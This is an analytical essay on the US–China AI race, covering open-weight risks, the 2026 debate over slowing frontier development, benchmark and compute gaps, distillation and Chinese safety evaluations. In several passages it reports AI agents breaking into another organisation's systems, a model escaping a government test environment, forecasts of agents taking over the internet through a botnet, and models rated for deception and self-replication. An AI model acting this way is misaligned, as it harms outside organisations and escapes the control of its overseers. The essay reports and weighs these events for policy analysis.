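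Developers can also spend the extra months on things other than preparing for the risks. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count in NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. American restrictions may be lengthening the lag. The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* reports that Moonshot's next flagship model could slip to about the middle of 2027. Moonshot would then have longer to prepare, but it would have less computing power, which safety tests also need.

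### Why the risk could be greater in China

A stronger version of the view is that some risks are worse in China, even though its models are weaker. The main reasons people give are limited safety testing and open weights.

When the US government issued its order in June, Anthropic switched Fable and Mythos off worldwide because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. Moonshot could not switch off every copy of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that got out of a British government test environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). If Moonshot found a serious danger, it could withdraw the model from its own service and publish a safer version, but downloaded copies would keep working.

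Safeguards are also weaker when people can download a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to run any of those checks. The model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but the person who downloaded it can weaken those refusals with further training. The developer will probably never find out.

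A weaker open model can therefore do more harm than a stronger closed one. Suppose that 1,000 people try to use each model for an attack. With the closed model, half the attempts would succeed if nobody intervened, but its developer stops 99 per cent of them, so ten people get through and five succeed. With the open model, only one attempt in ten succeeds, but nobody stops any attempts, so 100 people succeed. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the closed model's developer stopped only 80 per cent of attempts, the two models would produce the same number of successful attacks. If the attack needed a skill that the open model lacked completely, the open model would do no harm.

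Once American developers have effective safeguards on a capability, the danger from misuse may rise most when an open model catches up. With a six-month lag, defenders would then have roughly six months to prepare.

However, open weights are a release choice, and Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have released open models too, according to NDTV. Chinese policy could also change. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai during the summer to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones, though two people familiar with the talks said any limits might cover only future models.

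### What defenders gain, and who loses control

Supporters of open models reply that defenders can use them too. Hugging Face did so in July, when it found GLM-5.2 more useful than restricted American models. Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, argues in 香港01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？* that outsiders can also test and audit open models.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that restrictions can hinder legitimate work. An American laboratory could partly fix this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but it would have to decide whom to trust, and a hospital in Indonesia might wait a long time for access. Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers overall probably depends on how fast people repair the flaws that models reveal. A security team can use an open model to discover a flaw, but an attacker can use the same model to exploit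 it until everyone has installed the repair.

Another objection is that the argument about open weights concerns misuse, while most of the American warnings in 2026 concerned developers losing control of their own agents. Keeping a model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face in July. Open weights are not evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot is more likely to have such an accident during training.

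China is also exposed to misuse of foreign models, and a lag in its own development does not delay that danger. In September, China's state security minister warned that advanced American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, Reuters reported.

The two risks combine when someone downloads a model and builds agents with it. Zhu expects agent failures to grow from occasional accidents into a frequent, systemic risk as more organisations use agents, and many of those organisations will know far less about them than the company that made the model. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July because they were running on its own computers. The developer of a downloaded model would have to find out who was running it and ask them to stop.

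## The view that the warnings protect an American lead

Eric Xu took the American warnings at face value, as do people who expect Chinese models to cause the same trouble a few months later. Many Chinese commentators do not, and they point out that American companies are ahead and would therefore benefit from a general slowdown.

### The letter and the essay

The dispute grew out of two American documents. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet and did not mention China.

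The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, but the group did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI itself replied that the world would need pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

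Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was a fear that more capable agents that behaved as badly as those at OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

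His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development by itself.

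China matters most to the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the Americans gave up more time than that. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. According to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Global Times report, he expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also promised in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers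 time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

### Who objected, and for whom they spoke

The Chinese government said fairly little. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) interprets this as a reference to Amodei's warnings about China. If so, Guo was not denying that AI is dangerous. The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry, but it was responding to an American security advisory that accused Chinese developers of distillation.

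In an article translated by ChinaTalk, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained that certain countries use national security as a pretext for keeping advanced technology from others. It came out the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so he probably had not seen the essay when he wrote it.

State newspapers were much blunter. China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These editorials show what the authorities are happy for people to read, but they do not commit the government to a policy. According to CNA, Global Times also warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of loss of control, so the newspaper evidently accepts that the risk exists and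 objects to Amodei's proposed response.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. In a blog post on 13 September, speaking only for himself, he predicted that AI would probably match or surpass him at this work within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He was more afraid of who would own them. If a few companies controlled the best AI, he wrote, everyone else would have only feeble versions. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

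ChinaTalk calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported the post and that several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down. Liu had cut one passage short because he was worried about the censors, which suggests he wasn't writing as an official spokesman. His post is also poor evidence that Chinese engineers think American companies exaggerate what AI will be able to do, since he expects AI to become enormously capable and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI with it.

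### The case for suspicion

A critic can believe every warning and still object to a slowdown as the remedy, because slowing both countries equally would lengthen the American lead in time. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and that both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but Chinese developers now need twelve months instead of six to reach the Americans' current level.

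Amodei also wants to slow China whether or not it agrees. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing while restricting its chips and trying to widen the American lead. The two aims are logically compatible, since rivals do sign arms agreements, but Xiang's objection makes sense from Beijing's position, because China would lose chips now in return for later talks, which the United States would enter with a larger lead.

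Anthropic also wanted a wider lead before the summer's incidents. *2028* (2026), a policy paper it published in May, called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and said that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It added that safety talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. Anthropic also argued in May that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper checks. This earlier safety argument is some evidence against the suspicion that the company settled on the restrictions first and found a new reason for them in September.

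The evidence about the other companies is weaker. OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation, but a company can object to rivals copying its models without wanting to keep chips out of China.

The critics are also right that outsiders cannot check the most alarming claims. Amodei's forecast about the internet depends on how fast unreleased models are improving, and Xu said only the Americans know that. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Embedded evaluators would help, but METR, the group Amodei suggests, is also American, and a sceptic in Beijing may not find it much more convincing than Anthropic.

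### What the suspicion does not explain

OpenAI paused its own training twice, when no competitor had agreed to do the same. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the first pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have little reason to do this. The pauses were short, though, and a company whose agents are attacking strangers also has legal reasons to stop. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about its own agents, but they don't show that it would accept a long slowdown.

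Some of the evidence also comes from outside the companies with a lead to protect. Hugging Face, METR, Redwood Research and a British safety evaluation all reported some of the same behaviour. A Chinese sceptic might give more weight to DeepSeek's report of similar behaviour in its own agents. These findings support the claim that agents misbehave, but not a particular date for the takeover of the internet.

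President Trump's reaction is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an American plot. He called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States, whereas Chinese newspapers say that slowing down would preserve the American lead. They disagree because they have different slowdowns in mind. The Chinese editorials are about a plan that would hold back both countries, and Trump is talking about the United States slowing down alone. If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers kept up theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year.

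Trump's opposition makes it very unlikely that the warnings are government policy, but it is weaker evidence about the companies' motives. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up. They differ on how to prevent it. Trump has been open to selling China some Nvidia chips, such as the H200, and his administration has so far held off sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation.

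The companies may mean what they say. ChinaTalk describes a conversation in Seoul with a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years and was baffled by an account of Amodei's beliefs. Amodei thinks that AI will bring enormous national power and that democracies should therefore have it first, and the man could not believe that Amodei had no other motive. The article argues that Chinese political analysts look for motives in American balance sheets and opinion polls and often overlook sincere belief.

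This seems the most likely explanation of the essay. Amodei was open about wanting a wider American lead, but his critics have much less evidence that he invented or exaggerated the danger to get it. A Chinese developer may find little comfort in the distinction, since an opponent who sincerely believes in the danger will try just as hard to keep chips out of China.

### How large a lead would be enough

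Americans' beliefs about the gap also affect how cautious they think they can be. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used Chinese competition to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that the United States would fall behind if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. More recently, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

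Zilan Qian, who agreed with Xu that American staff may see more dangerous things, thinks this reasoning can always be used to argue against slowing down. In a December article for ChinaTalk, she writes that several people told her on a trip to Washington that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could be comfortable with pacing. She asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "the larger, the better".

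Qian asks why so many Americans still feel that China is catching up or winning when benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind. She examines six popular reasons, three about the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about its results (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). She thinks most of them have little to do with progress at the frontier, and that people often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

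On talent, Americans point to prominent researchers who have returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot. Qian cites research showing that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their shortage of compute gives researchers less freedom to test ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

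Qian mainly argues that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and memory, not electricity, and could not turn more of it into much more computing power during a slowdown. People worry about electricity because China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and China has less per person than the United States does.

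Qian's evidence shows that a few famous returnees and a big national grid are bad reasons to expect China to take the lead soon, but other reasons for worry remain. The study of 100 researchers covers people who had already left China, while 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of the country's top graduates never leave. DeepSeek has stayed within months of the frontier with a small staff, which could also alarm an American reader. Chinese developers are short of chips partly because of American export controls, so someone who supports those controls could accept everything Qian says about electricity and still conclude that the controls should stay.

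Qian also assumes that frontier capability is what counts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, agrees with her that safety rules would set America back very little, but suggests that China could win with weaker models by putting them into factories, drones and robots faster. An American could therefore fear losing to China while accepting that US models are more capable.

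Qian's diagnosis of anxiety is harder to establish, because it rests largely on her conversations and on policies that set no upper limit on the lead. People might also want a bigger lead for a more practical reason. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he says democracies should not slow down by more than their lead. A lead of six or seven months would not allow even one extra year, whereas the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would. That range could be the number Qian could not get in Washington. But her suspicion seems justified on this point, because Anthropic never said that it would slow down on reaching that lead, and by September Amodei was asking for one "as large as possible".

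The rule may be too strict, because it treats every month of American delay as a month that China gains. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers get much of their speed from distilling American models and copying methods that have already worked. If American laboratories held back new models for six months, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is in compute, and that this advantage would survive a slowdown. Parrack also considers how it might not, for example if China pooled its chips and the United States could not, or if export controls broke down.

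If this argument is right, the United States could slow down without China's agreement and probably stay ahead. That weakens the excuse Qian describes, but it also gives Chinese critics a reason to doubt that slowing down would be much of a sacrifice. American companies could answer these critics better by slowing down first and not asking for new chip controls in the same document.

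## How far Chinese models and compute trail those of the United States

In most independent tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones, though a few rankings showed hardly any gap. The difference in compute was much larger, with estimates of the American advantage ranging from about five to sixteen times. The capability figures do not cover unreleased American models.

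### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. American companies have made every model at the top of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

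At the end of 2025 the highest American score was 153.99, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest Chinese score was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The top score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, which gives a way of turning the gap into months:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per year × 12

The gap of 8.71 points comes to 7.0 months at 15 points a year, or 7.5 months at 14.

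The lag seems to have changed little since then. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Applying the formula in reverse gives a gap of 7 to 9 points. 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk give almost the same lag, but they may be relying on the same index, so their agreement isn't much extra evidence.

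The American frontier jumps whenever a company releases a strong model, but the conversion assumes that it advances at a steady rate. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.26, about two points below Grok 4, from the American company xAI. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored nearly five points higher than Alibaba's model. That release alone increased the lag calculated by the formula from less than two months to about four.

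It also treats the scores as exact. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153 points, which is consistent with a lag of anywhere from under a month to a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had almost the same score but a narrower range, which gives a lag of 5.5 to 9.5 months.

Even a precise estimate of the lag would only measure how long ago US models reached the level that Chinese models have reached now. Chinese models might take much more or much less time than that to reach the next level.

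Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but Qwen3-Max is closed and OpenAI has released an open model, so this gap does not measure how far China trails the United States. The conversion between points and months is also rough, since 8 points should come to more than six months. The two figures probably differ because American companies made some large jumps in 2026. Just after a jump, an open model can be many points behind even if it has only recently matched the previous best.

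### Tests that developers can prepare for

According to DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model that month and found a lag of about eight months.

The centre used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. The centre found the values that best fit all the results and rescaled them so that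 an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The gap varied a great deal from test to test. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

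| Test | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
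| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |

Developers can train their models on questions like those in a public test, and the questions themselves can end up in the training data by accident. Both are less likely with tasks that the testers keep private. This probably explains part of the difference between two months and eight. But the hacking challenges are public too, and V4 Pro did as badly on them as on the private tests. Several of the other public tests are now too easy to show much of a gap, because every model scores above 90.

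CAISI belongs to the department that enforces American chip controls, so it isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese models. However, it committed to its set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, found a shorter lag for a newer model. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, slightly below V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61. On one public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

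The testers used a prompt supplied by Z.ai on the mathematics tests. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a difference larger than the gap between Chinese and US models on some of those tests. Less thorough elicitation would therefore have made the Chinese model look weaker than it was.

### Rankings, percentages and votes

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. This kind of ranking depends partly on how many American companies are at the frontier, so if six of them release similar models in the same month, a Chinese model can fall six places while its lag barely grows.

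Tom's Hardware reports that in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That is a wide gap, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often models make things up. The formula for the Epoch index doesn't apply to these points because they are on a different scale.

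Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found instead that the gap was narrowing over the summer. It put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent.

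The gap between two models can vary widely from test to test, so a percentage means little unless the test is named. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on the science questions in the table and by 34 points on PortBench.

Stanford University's AI Index Report reached the conclusion most favourable to China: Chinese models caught up rapidly in quality over the past year and have largely erased the American advantage, according to Axios's summary. This is easiest to reconcile with the other measurements if quality means what users like. On LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, Chinese models had reached the top five by mid-2026 but had never come first, according to State of AI.

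Preference votes make the differences between models look small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the two are almost six points apart on the Epoch index, equivalent to nearly five months of progress at the usual rate. Most people probably don't ask questions hard enough to tell the models apart.

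El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test of ordinary programming in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven Chinese and American models to build a website for a fictional coffee seller. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max for $4.08, while Claude Fable 5 cost $48.99. A business that needs a website like this has no reason to pay more for a model that is months ahead. The risks that worry American laboratories involve tasks that most models still fail, and a test has to include such tasks to measure those risks.

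A developer can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Anyone who saw only those results would conclude that Moonshot had more or less caught up.

### The lag in hacking skill

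A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, British and American government testers published a much less flattering result, which covered only hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. This test gives a model known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each one. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in an average of 20.

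The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11.

The assessment doesn't convert these results into months, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

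Both did worse on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best American models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, so the headline range slightly understates it. However, the institute made no special effort to elicit the open models' full abilities and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the results concern only hacking.

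GLM-5.2's lag behind US models depends on the skill. On CAISI's tests, it was six months behind overall but four months behind at hacking. Someone who planned defences against hacking around the overall figure would have been two months late.

The short lag at hacking may not last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the British institute had ever measured. Because the lag is the time a Chinese model takes to match an American one, it cannot reflect those jumps until a Chinese model has made them too. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, before the jumps, and in July Kimi K3 was still well short of later models. Only Z.ai itself claims that it has since matched Mythos.

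### Compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China by late 2026. The gap may have grown, because American companies have been building data centres very quickly, but the two estimates probably measure different things.

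In May Anthropic, an interested party, cited a study that put the American advantage at about 11 times if Washington closed the loopholes. Tighter controls would be unlikely to reduce the advantage from 16 times to 11, so these figures can't be on the same basis either. The estimates all show a large gap but differ on its size.

The AI Futures Project cited public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also estimated that export controls made their computing power about 60 per cent more expensive. Together, these rough figures suggest that Chinese companies were buying less than a sixth as much computing power as American ones.

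Individual companies' compute matters more than national totals, because each developer trains its models on the chips it can get. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese startups MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, are much bigger than those two startups, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between the countries' largest companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and Google about 15 per cent. China's total share was about the same as Google's. If the Chinese government pooled most of the country's chips in one project, that project could have nearly as much compute as the leading American company, but every other Chinese developer would be short of chips.

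Chinese developers could also build bigger clusters, like the 256,000-card one that Huawei is testing. But according to Epoch AI, American laboratories will soon have data centres with millions of chips each. Huawei's cards also don't match Nvidia's. A Huawei system from 2025 needed about twice as much chip area as Nvidia's leading server for the same performance.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and Eric Xu of Huawei has admitted that his company cannot make up the shortfall. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Xu's admission is consistent with that projection, although Huawei may not mind people knowing that demand for its chips exceeds supply.

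Chinese developers have found ways to use American chips as well as Huawei's. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal in May because American law covered the sale of the chips but not their remote use. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting them out. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and Z.ai has allegedly delayed its releases.

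Chinese chip factories are unlikely to close the compute gap soon. The AI Futures Project expected significant domestic chip production in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

### Distillation and other ways to do more with less

Diminishing returns to compute partly explain why China is only about seven months behind the United States with perhaps a sixteenth of the compute. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, as ChinaTalk points out, so a tenfold advantage might give a lead of only a step or two.

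Developers also get very different results from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-5 took about 16 times as many, though that figure is speculative, and GPT-5 scored five points higher. xAI's Grok 3 took more than 80 times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored six points lower. However, Grok 3 was several months older, and methods improve quickly.

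A shortage of chips gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute, and DeepSeek has found some important ones. Epoch AI doubts that this closes the gap. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on far more chips, and they can also run many more experiments. Chinese developers can copy American advances too. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything.

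Distillation helps more. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 to train some smaller Qwen models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent after this training, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. The model being trained needs to be fairly large, but it doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its interactions with Claude.

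The essay's author guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a similar level with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Models still have to learn some skills by trial and error, which takes additional compute. Distilled models may also do better on particular tests than in general. That would explain the pattern in DeepSeek's scores, but so would preparing for public tests.

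On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities" against advanced American models. Beijing replied that many AI companies use distillation and asked Washington not to make "unfounded accusations". That reply does not fully address the accusation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the agencies were objecting to unauthorised access and other methods of extracting restricted capabilities, not to distillation itself. She added that the allegations were still contested.

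Anthropic, one of the companies that say they are victims, accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. In September it also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American laboratories, instead of six or seven, if they could not follow them so closely. Followers can distill American models, and they can also buy the same training exercises later for less money. The estimate is loose because nobody can observe how China would do without American models to learn from, but it implies that following the Americans cuts China's lag by about half.

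American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and laboratories increasingly hide their models' written reasoning, which is useful for training other models. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but it starts from a Mozilla estimate of three to six months that was for open-weight models, not for China. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap may be widening, and Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

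Measurements in 2027 should show how much Chinese developers have depended on American models and chips. If the curbs hold and the lag still stays near seven months, the developers' dependence was smaller than Anthropic and ChinaTalk believe.

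## Whether dangerous capabilities and behaviour already appear in Chinese models

Chinese models often have safeguards that are easy to defeat, and they already show some of the behaviour that American laboratories report in their own models. But no test or disclosure published so far shows a Chinese model breaking into another organisation's systems on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

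Researchers use the word "risk" for several things. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, some measure propensities, and others measure how easily someone can bypass a model's safeguards and get it to do harm that its developer trained it to refuse. If Xu meant that Chinese models are still too weak to pose the risks, they should fall short mainly on the capability tests.

### What Chinese evaluators found

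Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has published two editions of a broad risk analysis. The first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested 18 models in seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Eight came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, nine from American companies and one from Mistral in France.

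The laboratory sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. It considers green models fit for routine use and yellow models in need of stronger precautions. A developer should stop developing or releasing a red model until it has reduced the risk. In July 2025 no model was red, and all were green for cyber attacks. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were yellow for deception or self-replication. Most models were yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were yellow for biological and chemical risks.

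These overall findings do not distinguish between Chinese and American models, which is weak evidence against the idea that the risks exist only in America. However, the laboratory set the boundaries between the zones itself, in a framework it wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Models in both countries were also much weaker in mid-2025 than a year later.

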